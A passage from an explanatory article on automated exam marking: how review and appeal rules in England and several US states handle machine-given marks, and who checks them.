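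This standard suits automated marking badly. If a marker gives an essay 13 and the reviewer would have given it 15, the 13 stands, because the board has no reason to prefer the reviewer's judgement to the marker's. If software gave the 13, there may have been no earlier judgement to respect. A board could ask only whether the mark was reasonable, regardless of its source. That would treat all candidates alike, but some would never have an expert judge their work. Or the board could have a person mark the work afresh whenever a machine-marked candidate asks for a review, which would favour candidates whose schools were willing to ask.

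Bauckham described another difficulty to MPs. He imagined a reviewer finding that the AI should have given a candidate a mark, and asked about the other candidates it had marked: "Are they all wrong, even if they have not asked for a review?"

Ofqual's existing rules give a partial answer. If an appeal leads a board to discover a failure in its assessment process, the board must take all reasonable steps to identify other candidates affected by the failure and to correct or reduce the harm. If software gave every pairing answer one mark when the rubric allowed three, the board should therefore look for the other affected candidates after a single successful appeal. The essay is harder because a two-mark difference could reveal a fault in the scorer or an ordinary disagreement, and one script can't show which. The board would need people to mark a sample of similar essays before it knew whether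 anyone else was affected.

### Where a machine's mark can be final

Unlike Ofqual, some American states allow software alone to score written answers. It does so for many answers in the Texas and New Jersey tests, and in Massachusetts people check only a tenth of younger pupils' essays. Several of these tests mainly track the progress of pupils and schools, though Texas has also required high-school students to pass some of its tests to graduate.

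The United States has no general federal law like Article 22. FERPA, a federal law on student records, lets parents ask a school to correct inaccurate information, but they can't use it to dispute the judgement behind a grade. Whether a human reads a pupil's answer therefore depends mostly on the state's rules for its tests.

Under rules like those in Texas, the pairing answer would reach a person only if the software flagged it or the school district asked for a re-mark. Schools in England have to pay for reviews, and usually get the money back only if the grade changes. Two extra marks often won't change a grade, so an English school might decide the pairing candidate's case isn't worth pursuing. But a person should at least have played some part in marking her answer the first time.
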